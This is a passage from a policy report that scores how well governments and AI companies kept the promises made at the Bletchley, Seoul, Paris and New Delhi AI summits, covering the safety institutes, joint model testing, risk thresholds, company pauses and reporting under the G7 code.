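Supporters of the report think governments need a shared assessment before they can reach later agreements. Governments are unlikely to accept a burdensome limit unless they believe the risk is real and think their rivals believe it too. An assessment is harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda when many governments chose the experts and some of those experts are Chinese. After Bletchley, the UK government told Parliament that attendees had agreed to base future AI safety decisions on appropriate evidence.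 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand" when he made a similar case for the UN's panel.

In an interview with Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*), Bengio said that growing evidence made him more optimistic about an international agreement, because each country has an interest in getting the others to follow rules, as with nuclear weapons. He did not expect a treaty from the 2026 summit in India. An article in Lawfare argues that if leaders do nothing now, they may have to respond to a crisis in a hurry and without the trust they need. The discussion seems to have become more concrete. A speaker quoted in China Daily recalled little consensus in 2023 about what AI could do, and thought there was now far more evidence to work with.

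The opposing view is that the report gives governments something to show for a summit while they put off harder decisions. Nobody at Bletchley specified a finding that would oblige governments to start negotiating, and the report's writers cannot recommend that they do so. Governments can also always wait for another edition. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. A government that would rather not act can keep citing the risk of acting early.

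The US withdrawal counts against a simple version of the first view. Evidence for several risks grew between the two editions, yet fewer governments backed the second. Supporters can reasonably reply that shared evidence is necessary but not sufficient, though this makes their claim much harder to test. The second view also has a problem, because it assumes that governments would have agreed on something stronger without a report to commission. The Seoul ministers announced their plan to work on risk thresholds in the month the interim report came out, so having a report did not stop them from at least proposing more. On this evidence, the report has not yet led to an agreement on limits, but it probably has not prevented one.

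### Scoring the promise

The Bletchley statement contains five commitments, none of which is a behavioural constraint.

| Commitment | Class | What would break it | Lenient reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the report before the next summit | Report | No report by 21 May 2024 | Kept | Partly kept |
| Set up an advisory panel from the countries attending | Institution | No panel, or one without many of those countries | Kept | Kept |
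| Provide a secretariat | Institution | No UK staff for the project | Kept | Kept |
| Sustain a shared understanding as AI advances | Procedure | No further editions | Kept | Partly kept |
| Inform the UN's advisory body | Procedure | Nothing that an outsider could observe | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |

The full report was more than six months late, so the lenient reader can count the first commitment as kept only by accepting the interim report as a substitute. The strict reader objects that the interim report was unfinished in the view of its authors. On the fourth commitment, the strict reader deducts half a mark because the United States dropped out, while the lenient reader is satisfied because new editions continued to be published.

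The lenient rate is therefore 4 ÷ 4, or 100 per cent, and the strict rate is (2 + 1) ÷ 4, or 75 per cent. Both rates exclude one commitment.

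## What became of the AI safety institutes and joint testing?

The British and American AI safety institutes still existed in late 2026, though both had changed their names and the American one had a small fraction of the British budget. Governments set up the international network they had discussed at Seoul, and its members have tested models together. But neither Britain nor the United States requires companies to submit a model for testing before releasing it.

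### What governments promised about testing

The UK government issued a safety-testing statement at Bletchley in which ten countries and the EU recognised their "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders test frontier models. They wanted tests before and after release, covering capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society. Each government's role concerns models from its own country, which in practice leaves most of the work to the United States. Of the companies in the discussion, only Mistral, in France, and the American-owned Google DeepMind, in London, were based outside the United States.

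Most of the other promises were qualified. The governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". They would share results with countries where a model was going to be used, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". They would also develop best practices and, "in due course", shared standards. The only clear deadline was for the UK's new institute, which was to have a testing process ready for models released in 2024.

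The governments that stated their ambition for a network at Seoul also listed steps, which "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating evaluations together (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). The word "may" lets a government take none of these steps and still keep its word.

### The British and American institutes

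The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and the United States announced its own at about the same time. The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

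The United States has most of the leading AI developers and Britain has few, but the US spends far less on testing their models. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October.

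The American centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST has filled in since then. In November two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear officials could now soften findings to please the industry. Others think a centre closer to the president might get more attention and money.

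AP also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress asked why it no longer released reports on how safely particular systems performed. Two related releases followed in October, but they do not replace those reports. The centre issued ten voluntary practices, written with two other agencies, for incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. Scale AI, a company that works with the centre, released a test of 600 chemistry questions, some of which could help with either harmless or dangerous work. Scale ran about 30 models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

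Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes results. In a 2026 study, it compared the hacking skills of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the newer figure holds, a government that finds a dangerous hacking skill in a closed model may have only a few months before people can download a model with a similar skill.

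### The network and its joint tests

The network first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement lists bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Kenya had not been part of the Seoul agreement. Germany and Italy had, but neither is a member in its own right.

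The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise that month, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to invent information that was not in a text it was given. Meta had released the model for anyone to download four months earlier, so the testers did not have to negotiate access.

Singapore's institute led a second exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers used more than 6,000 translated prompts and found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. They also compared human judgements of the answers with an AI model's and found that the AI model's reliability as a judge varied.

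A third exercise in 2025 covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The testers looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, but focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores. The three exercises were useful practice in measurement, but they did not settle whether any new model was safe to release.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the omission. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network's new coordinator called the change a re-focus on long-term priorities. The more technical name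 may have made it easier for the United States to stay, since the country had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name.

All ten members were still listed in 2026, when the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice for independent testers on choosing tests, making results comparable, keeping logs and getting a model to perform at its best. The last matters because a poorly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The members plan to work on guidance for AI agents next.

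The Canadian institute argued that testers should be as open as possible about their methods, but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. Withholding details makes joint testing difficult, because the results that matter most to other governments are often the hardest to share.

### Who gets to test a model before release?

The table shows the main arrangements and some of the models that the two institutes tested or asked to test.

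| Tester | Company | Models | Basis for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Anthropic and OpenAI | New models, mostly unnamed | Agreements of August 2024, since renegotiated |
| US | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | New models, mostly unnamed | Agreements of May 2026 |
| UK and US together | Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Voluntary |
| UK and US together | OpenAI | o1, 2024 | Voluntary |
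| UK | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Voluntary |
| UK | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Anthropic did not provide it |

The American centre renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often supply models with safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can find out what a model can do as well as what it normally refuses to do. Some tests take place in classified settings.

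The public cannot tell from a count of 40 which models the centre tested, what it found or what the companies did about it. NIST claims only that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". In the best-known examples, from September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described fixing weaknesses in their safeguards that the British and American testers had found. Testing therefore seems to have changed some products, at least by the companies' own accounts. There is no well-documented case of a government test delaying a release, and neither institute has the power to order a delay.

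Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept the American system voluntary. It told agencies to write a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out using the framework to require a licence or permission for new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House finished the framework in August, Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). It had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

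That September, British access became a diplomatic problem. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

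The British institute did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to certain American organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but noted that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month.

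The American request did not clearly break the Bletchley promise, under which the country where a developer is based leads testing and works with other governments only "as appropriate". But the episode showed that British testers need the US government's cooperation as well as the companies'.

Weeks later, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. If the report is right, the companies can again choose whether to give the UK early access.

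On 10 November two members of the US Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. The bill was still in committee that month. In the UK, a 10 Downing Street press release from the start of December, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked companies to work with it on new standards. He did not announce a requirement for developers to submit models.

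### Did the summits create the institutes?

In May 2024 the British government presented its Bletchley summit as the start of a trend in creating AI safety institutes. In a press release, reprinted in full in India Education Diary's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, it listed the American, Japanese and Singaporean institutes among those created since the UK launched the first one at the summit. The Atlantic Council gave a similar list, adding the EU's AI office and its safety unit.

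The British and American governments announced their institutes at or just before the Bletchley summit, so neither was carrying out a promise it had made there. In the testing statement, the UK presented its institute as already launched. The Seoul Declaration also supported efforts that were already under way.

The summit may still have had an effect before anyone signed anything. A host government wants something to announce, and a deadline can push officials to settle a plan they might otherwise have delayed. The United States may also have wanted an institute once it knew the UK would have one. But these would be effects of holding a summit, and they are little evidence of whether governments keep the promises they make there.

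The case that the declarations made a difference is stronger for Japan and Singapore, which set up their institutes between the two summits. But both countries had their own reasons to want expertise in AI and could have copied the British model without any declaration. The case is strongest for the network, because governments announced their ambition to form it in May 2024 and cited the Seoul statement when they launched it in November. Some already had bilateral agreements on AI safety, so cooperation would probably have continued anyway, but perhaps between pairs of countries instead of among ten members.

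### Scoring the promises

The table covers the main commitments in the two statements. The others either overlap with these or are too vague to break, such as the plan to "explore" staff exchanges.

| Commitment | Class | What would break it | Lenient reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a British testing process ready for models released in 2024 | Institution | No British test of a 2024 model | Kept | Kept |
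| See that outsiders test frontier models before and after release | Procedure | A government with leading developers arranges no such tests | Kept | Partly kept |
| Invest in public testing capability | Institution | No publicly funded testing bodies | Kept | Partly kept |
| Share results with countries where a model will be used | Procedure | Nothing, since a government can call sharing unsafe | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |
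| Develop best practices together | Report | No joint guidance | Kept | Partly kept |
| Develop shared standards "in due course" | Report | Nothing, since there is no deadline | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |
| Develop an international network | Institution | No network | Kept | Kept |
| Take steps that "may include" joint evaluations | Procedure | Nothing, since every step is optional | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |

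On a lenient reading, NIST's count of evaluations is enough evidence of testing before release. A strict reading also requires knowing which models were evaluated, and the American agreements include five companies but not Meta or Amazon, which both took part at Bletchley. A strict score would also be half a mark lower for investment, because the qualifier "depending on their circumstances" makes that commitment untestable, and half a mark lower for best practices, because Germany and Italy are not members of the network that wrote the guidance.

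The lenient rate is 5 ÷ 5, or 100 per cent, and the strict rate is (2 + 1.5) ÷ 5, or 70 per cent. Both rates leave out three commitments. If governments had broken all three, the rates would fall to 63 and 44 per cent.

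## What happened to the risk thresholds promised at Seoul?

The governments that agreed at Seoul to plan shared risk thresholds had none to offer when the Paris summit opened in February 2025. The texts from Paris and the next summit, in New Delhi, contain none either. Several AI companies, which made a separate promise at Seoul, did publish their own thresholds, but at least one has since weakened its promise to stop work when it cannot contain a risk.

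### What the ministers planned

In a statement reproduced by the Australian government, the Seoul ministers planned to "identify thresholds at which the level of risk" would be severe without safeguards and to "define frontier AI model or system capabilities that could pose severe risks". They had less than nine months to develop proposals before the Paris summit. They also committed to working with companies, civil society and academics, and acknowledged needing more evidence about some of the risks.

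A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which someone has to take extra precautions. A speed limit is one example. A risk threshold limits the probability of harm. In aviation, for instance, the US regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

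AI developers more often use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as helping terrorists make a biological weapon. To test this, a developer could give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare the plans they produce. If the novices with the model did much better, the model would have crossed the threshold, and the developer would have to add safeguards or hold it back.

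In the UK government's press release at the end of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work out the thresholds at which risks become severe.

### From Seoul to Paris

The most visible work on thresholds after Seoul was an OECD consultation, which surveyed 166 experts and took comments from another 45 participants between August and October 2024. Early results were presented that November. According to the meeting summary (OECD, 2025), most respondents thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different purposes called for different kinds of threshold. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and enforce.

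Respondents disagreed about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, which is the part that would bind anyone. They also pointed out that nobody can reliably estimate the risks. Some experts at the meeting distinguished the level of risk, which researchers can study, from the level society should tolerate, which is a value judgement. More research could help governments estimate the risk, but they would have to negotiate how much of it to tolerate.

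*AI risk thresholds*, a paper written by the think tank Centre for Future Generations for the Paris summit, urged governments to agree that international thresholds were necessary and to settle on steps for the following months.

Three days before the summit opened, the OECD and the UK's AI safety institute held an official side event, a two-hour session on thresholds at a university outside Paris. The programme in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* cites the Seoul ministers' ambition. The speakers included a nuclear regulation specialist, an aerospace engineer and staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI office.

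Some participants doubted that AI thresholds could be as precise as those in aviation, because frontier models are new, change constantly and have too many uses for anyone to list the ways they could fail. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The OECD write-up ends with open questions, including what to do if a model crosses a threshold.

The full *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* came out on 29 August 2025, more than six months after the summit. In it, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) still considered it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how anyone should set them. They also mention thresholds in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, but those are the EU's own rules, not a joint proposal from the Seoul governments.

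The difficulty of measurement explains why governments had no precise numbers by February 2025, but it is a weaker excuse for having no proposals at all. The ministers wanted a draft to consider rather than a finished standard, and a list of dangerous capabilities with a suggested response to each would have been enough. Companies wrote rough thresholds for much the same risks in the same period.

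### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

The table traces risk thresholds across the summits. The numbers for Paris and New Delhi come from endorser lists that two governments published, and other counts differ slightly.

| Summit | Who backed the text | US | UK | China | Shared thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Planned |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | None |
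| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Not yet held | – | – | – | Not among the announced priorities |

France had renamed its event the AI Action Summit, and its statement deals mostly with access to AI, jobs, energy and development (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). In a short passage on safety, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. They do not mention thresholds, biological weapons or models that evade human oversight, all of which the Seoul ministers had discussed at length.

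The United States and the United Kingdom stayed off the list. A British spokesperson complained that the text had too little on global governance, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. But their absence doesn't explain the missing thresholds, because 21 of the 27 countries in the Seoul ministers' statement appear on the Canadian list. Most of the governments that had planned to develop proposals therefore accepted a text without thresholds. Signatory counts vary, probably because some joined late. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counts 61 countries instead of 58, and HRD's article counts 64 signatories in all.

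Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argued that Paris had ignored the Seoul promises entirely, which is accurate about what the governments agreed but slightly unfair given the official side event. The article also noted that the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reported extreme disappointment among civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley.

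The New Delhi declaration went further in the same direction. It was released on 21 February 2026, a day later than expected, and its backers included both the United States and China, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policies. It also welcomes a voluntary online collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The text published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the word "safety". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

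The embassy's list shows that 25 of the 27 Seoul countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye. The UK's support is hard to reconcile with its complaint a year earlier, because the New Delhi text offers even less on governance than the Paris one. One explanation is that governments will sign almost anything that requires nothing of them, and that the host gained the support of the two largest AI powers by asking for very little. But the American and British governments may also have objected to other parts of the Paris text, so comparing the two texts on governance can't confirm this explanation.

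Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The Geneva summit has two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry them out (Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*). The second priority could include thresholds, but the published outline does not promise any.

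### What the companies promised

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists most of the leading American developers, along with Mistral in France, Zhipu in China, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and two organisations in the United Arab Emirates. The UK government added more names on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, according to the update note on *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

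Each company undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)). A framework had to contain:

- thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, with examples and an explanation of how the company chose them
- a way of checking how close a model is to a threshold
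- the safeguards that would keep the risk below it
- the steps the company would take if a model reached it

This is far more specific than anything the governments committed to. The companies also agreed that their thresholds should match any relevant international agreements their home governments had joined. Because the governments produced no shared thresholds, that clause had little to refer to.

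At least four of the original 16 had published thresholds around the time of the deadline. The OECD programme for the Paris session lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the OECD's later write-up adds Meta. Bengio et al. count twelve companies, but their figure covers all of 2025 and includes companies that only updated an older framework. Even if all twelve were original signatories, at least four of the 16 neither published nor updated a framework that year, although some of those might have published one earlier.

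Counting the published frameworks also doesn't show how careful each one is. Participants in the Paris session noticed that the frameworks concentrate on similar risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and AI systems acting autonomously. They saw some advantage in capability thresholds, because governments and other outsiders can test for capabilities too. But they warned that companies might all overlook the same dangers, and that the evidence for hacking risks is much stronger than the evidence for autonomy risks. Google DeepMind and Meta both had staff on the panel, so these remarks are not an independent assessment.

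The Seoul pledge probably did not cause the earliest frameworks. None of the companies quoted in the British press release credited Seoul with its decision to write one. OpenAI's representative said the company had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before. Amazon's came closest to giving the pledge as a reason for future action, saying that companies should be open about how they were "honoring their global commitments". The pledge is more likely to have mattered to companies that had no framework in May 2024, because it gave them a deadline and a list of what to include.

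### The promise to stop

In the pledge's strongest sentence, which covers extreme cases, companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. This constrains their behaviour and could be expensive. Bengio welcomed it at the time but expected that governments would have to add regulation.

The company itself sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It can therefore avoid stopping by choosing a high threshold or taking an optimistic view of its safeguards. An outsider would learn that a company had broken the promise only if the company admitted that the risk was too high and carried on anyway.

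In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The rationale for such a condition is that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival takes its place. But companies are most tempted to take risks when competition is close, so the new policy removes the promise when it would matter most.

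Whether Anthropic's revision broke the Seoul pledge depends on a clause near the start of the pledge, which says that companies' "approaches" to meeting the commitments "may evolve in the future" if they explain the changes publicly. On a generous reading, this clause allowed the revision. On a stricter reading, a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds, but must still stop if it fails to do so. The generous reading has some support in the text, because the clause applies to all the numbered paragraphs, and these discuss both keeping risks below the thresholds and stopping.

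OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training later that year. In August OpenAI announced that it had suspended some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic described a several-week pause in some of its riskier training in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, AP reported. It also shelved a model planned for October after internal safety tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

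These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop even when doing so hurts it. They are weaker evidence that the Seoul promise works, because the companies were mostly reacting to incidents involving their own AI agents and decided for themselves what to pause and for how long. A company worried about its security, reputation or legal position would have had reason to do the same without signing anything.

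### Scoring the promises

The table covers the promises governments made at the summits about thresholds, safety and meeting again. It leaves out the Paris signatories' statements on the UN's scientific panel and dialogue, which have their own resolution.

| Commitment | Class | What would break it | Lenient reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet again in 2024 (Bletchley) | Procedure | No summit in 2024 | Kept | Kept |
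| Meet again in France (Seoul) | Procedure | No summit in France | Kept | Kept |
| Develop proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit (Seoul) | Report | No joint proposals by 10 February 2025 | Partly kept | Not kept |
| Keep addressing risks to information and continue work on transparency (Paris) | Procedure | Nothing, since any activity would count | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |
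| Continue cooperating to turn shared aspirations into action (New Delhi) | Procedure | Nothing, for the same reason | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |

A lenient reading gives half a mark for the thresholds because the ministers had planned to work with outsiders, and the OECD and the British institute did consult them, but a strict reading requires the proposals themselves. Although the ministers called this an "ambition", they named a product and a date, so anyone could see that they had missed it. The commitment counts as a report because they undertook only to write something for governments to consider, which would not have limited what any company or government could do.

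Both readers count two of the three scored commitments as kept, and both of those were promises to hold another meeting. The lenient reader gives half credit for the third, for a rate of (2 + ½) ÷ 3, or 83 per cent. The strict reader gives none, for a rate of 2 ÷ 3, or 67 per cent. Both rates leave out two other commitments. If governments had broken those, the rates would fall to 50 and 40 per cent.

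These rates exclude the companies' pledge because it is not an accord between governments. If the pledge were scored by the same rule, both readers would count the promise to publish frameworks as partly kept, since the evidence confirms that some of the 16 companies published them but not that all did. On the promise to stop, the lenient reader would accept the companies' accounts of their pauses and deduct half a mark for Anthropic's revision. The strict reader would find that promise impossible to judge, because no outsider can confirm which models exceeded a company's thresholds.

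## Did companies report under the G7 code of conduct?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have each reported twice on how they follow the G7 code, while Meta and xAI have not reported. By the end of November 2026 the OECD, which runs the reporting scheme for the G7, had published 60 reports from 44 organisations. Nobody routinely checks whether the reports are true, and a company that does not report faces no penalty.

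### The eleven actions

In full, the eleven actions that the G7 code asks of AI developers are to:

1. find and reduce risks during development, partly through testing by outsiders
2. watch for weaknesses and misuse after release
3. publish what their systems can and cannot do
4. share information about incidents with other companies, governments and researchers
5. adopt risk management policies and disclose them
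6. protect their models against hackers and dishonest staff
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks
8. prioritise research on reducing risks
9. prioritise systems that address problems such as climate change and disease
10. help to develop technical standards and use them
11. manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property

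Many of the actions listed in the code are qualified by phrases such as "where appropriate" or "where technically feasible". The code's strongest statement, which is outside the list, is that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This is the closest the code comes to a limit, but the governments did not say who decides when a risk is substantial.

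The code did not bind any company when governments agreed to it. A company can endorse it publicly, as the American start-up Inflection AI did in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. Inflection welcomed the idea of extending to other countries the promises that companies had made at the White House in July 2023. But an endorsement takes little effort, and Inflection has never appeared on the OECD's list of reports.

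An organisation that commits to the code and completes a questionnaire gets its name and logo on an OECD web page, according to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In theory, business customers can then compare the reports and choose more careful suppliers, which would give other companies a reason to join.

### From the pilot to version 2.0

In March 2024 the G7's technology ministers committed to developing a way to monitor use of the code, and the G7 then asked the OECD for help, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD ran a pilot with 20 organisations in ten countries from 19 July to 6 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The full scheme opened on 7 February 2025, fifteen months after the code came out.

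OECD publications give the number of first-round reports as 19, 20 or 25. The differences come mostly from timing. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, added the twentieth in May 2025, and the OECD's analysis that September was based on those 20. Four more arrived in October and November, and the Indian firm Infosys brought the total to 25 on 29 December. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page wrongly says that the 2025 analysis covered all 25, since five of them came later.

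The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI systems, and updated the questions to cover AI agents. Organisations had to submit their reports by 1 September to be included in the next review. By 30 November the OECD had listed 35 reports since the launch, 16 from organisations that had reported in the first round and 19 from new ones. All but four have the same publication date, 2 October, so readers cannot tell from the list which organisations met the September deadline.

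### Which leading developers reported?

| Developer | First round | Since version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Reported |
| Anthropic | April 2025 | Reported |
| Google | April 2025 | Reported |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | Reported |
| Amazon | October 2025 | Pledged, but no report yet |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged, but no report yet |
| Meta | No report | No report |
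| xAI | No report | No report |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No report | No report |

DeepSeek and Alibaba may not have been eligible, because participants must be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another place that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. This rule didn't exclude Meta and xAI, which are based in the United States, an OECD country. A company missing from the table may still disclose a good deal elsewhere. Meta, for example, published a safety framework around the deadline in the companies' Seoul pledge.

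The companies that pledged early all reported. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that committed to taking part when the framework launched in 2025. Twelve were in the first batch of reports, and Amazon followed six months later. In 2026 more than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version, but only about 20 had done so by the end of November. The others can still report at any time, so they have not necessarily broken their pledge.

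Participation also seems to depend on which government is promoting the scheme. Japan started the Hiroshima process during its G7 presidency, and of the 25 organisations in the first round, nine were Japanese and none were French. After France took over the presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0, ten of the 19 newcomers were French. No organisation on the list is registered as British or Italian, although both countries belong to the G7.

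### Two answers about risk

The questionnaire's first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The opening section has eight questions about how an organisation identifies and evaluates risk.

In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company answered one of the eight questions on risk assessment with "yes", confirming that it uses incident reports. It answered the other seven, including how it classifies risks, by referring readers to its website, which may have changed since April 2025. The website may well be informative, but the report itself contains almost no information on risk assessment.

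OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is three times as long and explains much more. OpenAI grades models on several dangerous capabilities and requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model graded "High" or further develops one graded "Critical". More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for harmful behaviour in GPT-4o before OpenAI launched it.

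OpenAI does not say in its answer how often those testers succeeded or what it changed as a result. It also says it compares risks with "defined risk thresholds" but does not give the thresholds. The answer links to a longer document about GPT-4o, which may contain the missing results, but a reader comparing 20 companies would have to repeat that search for each one.

Part of the problem is that none of the questionnaire's 39 questions covers whether a company has ever delayed or cancelled a system because of a risk. A company could answer them all fully without revealing whether its risk assessments had ever changed a decision.

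### What the reports show as a group

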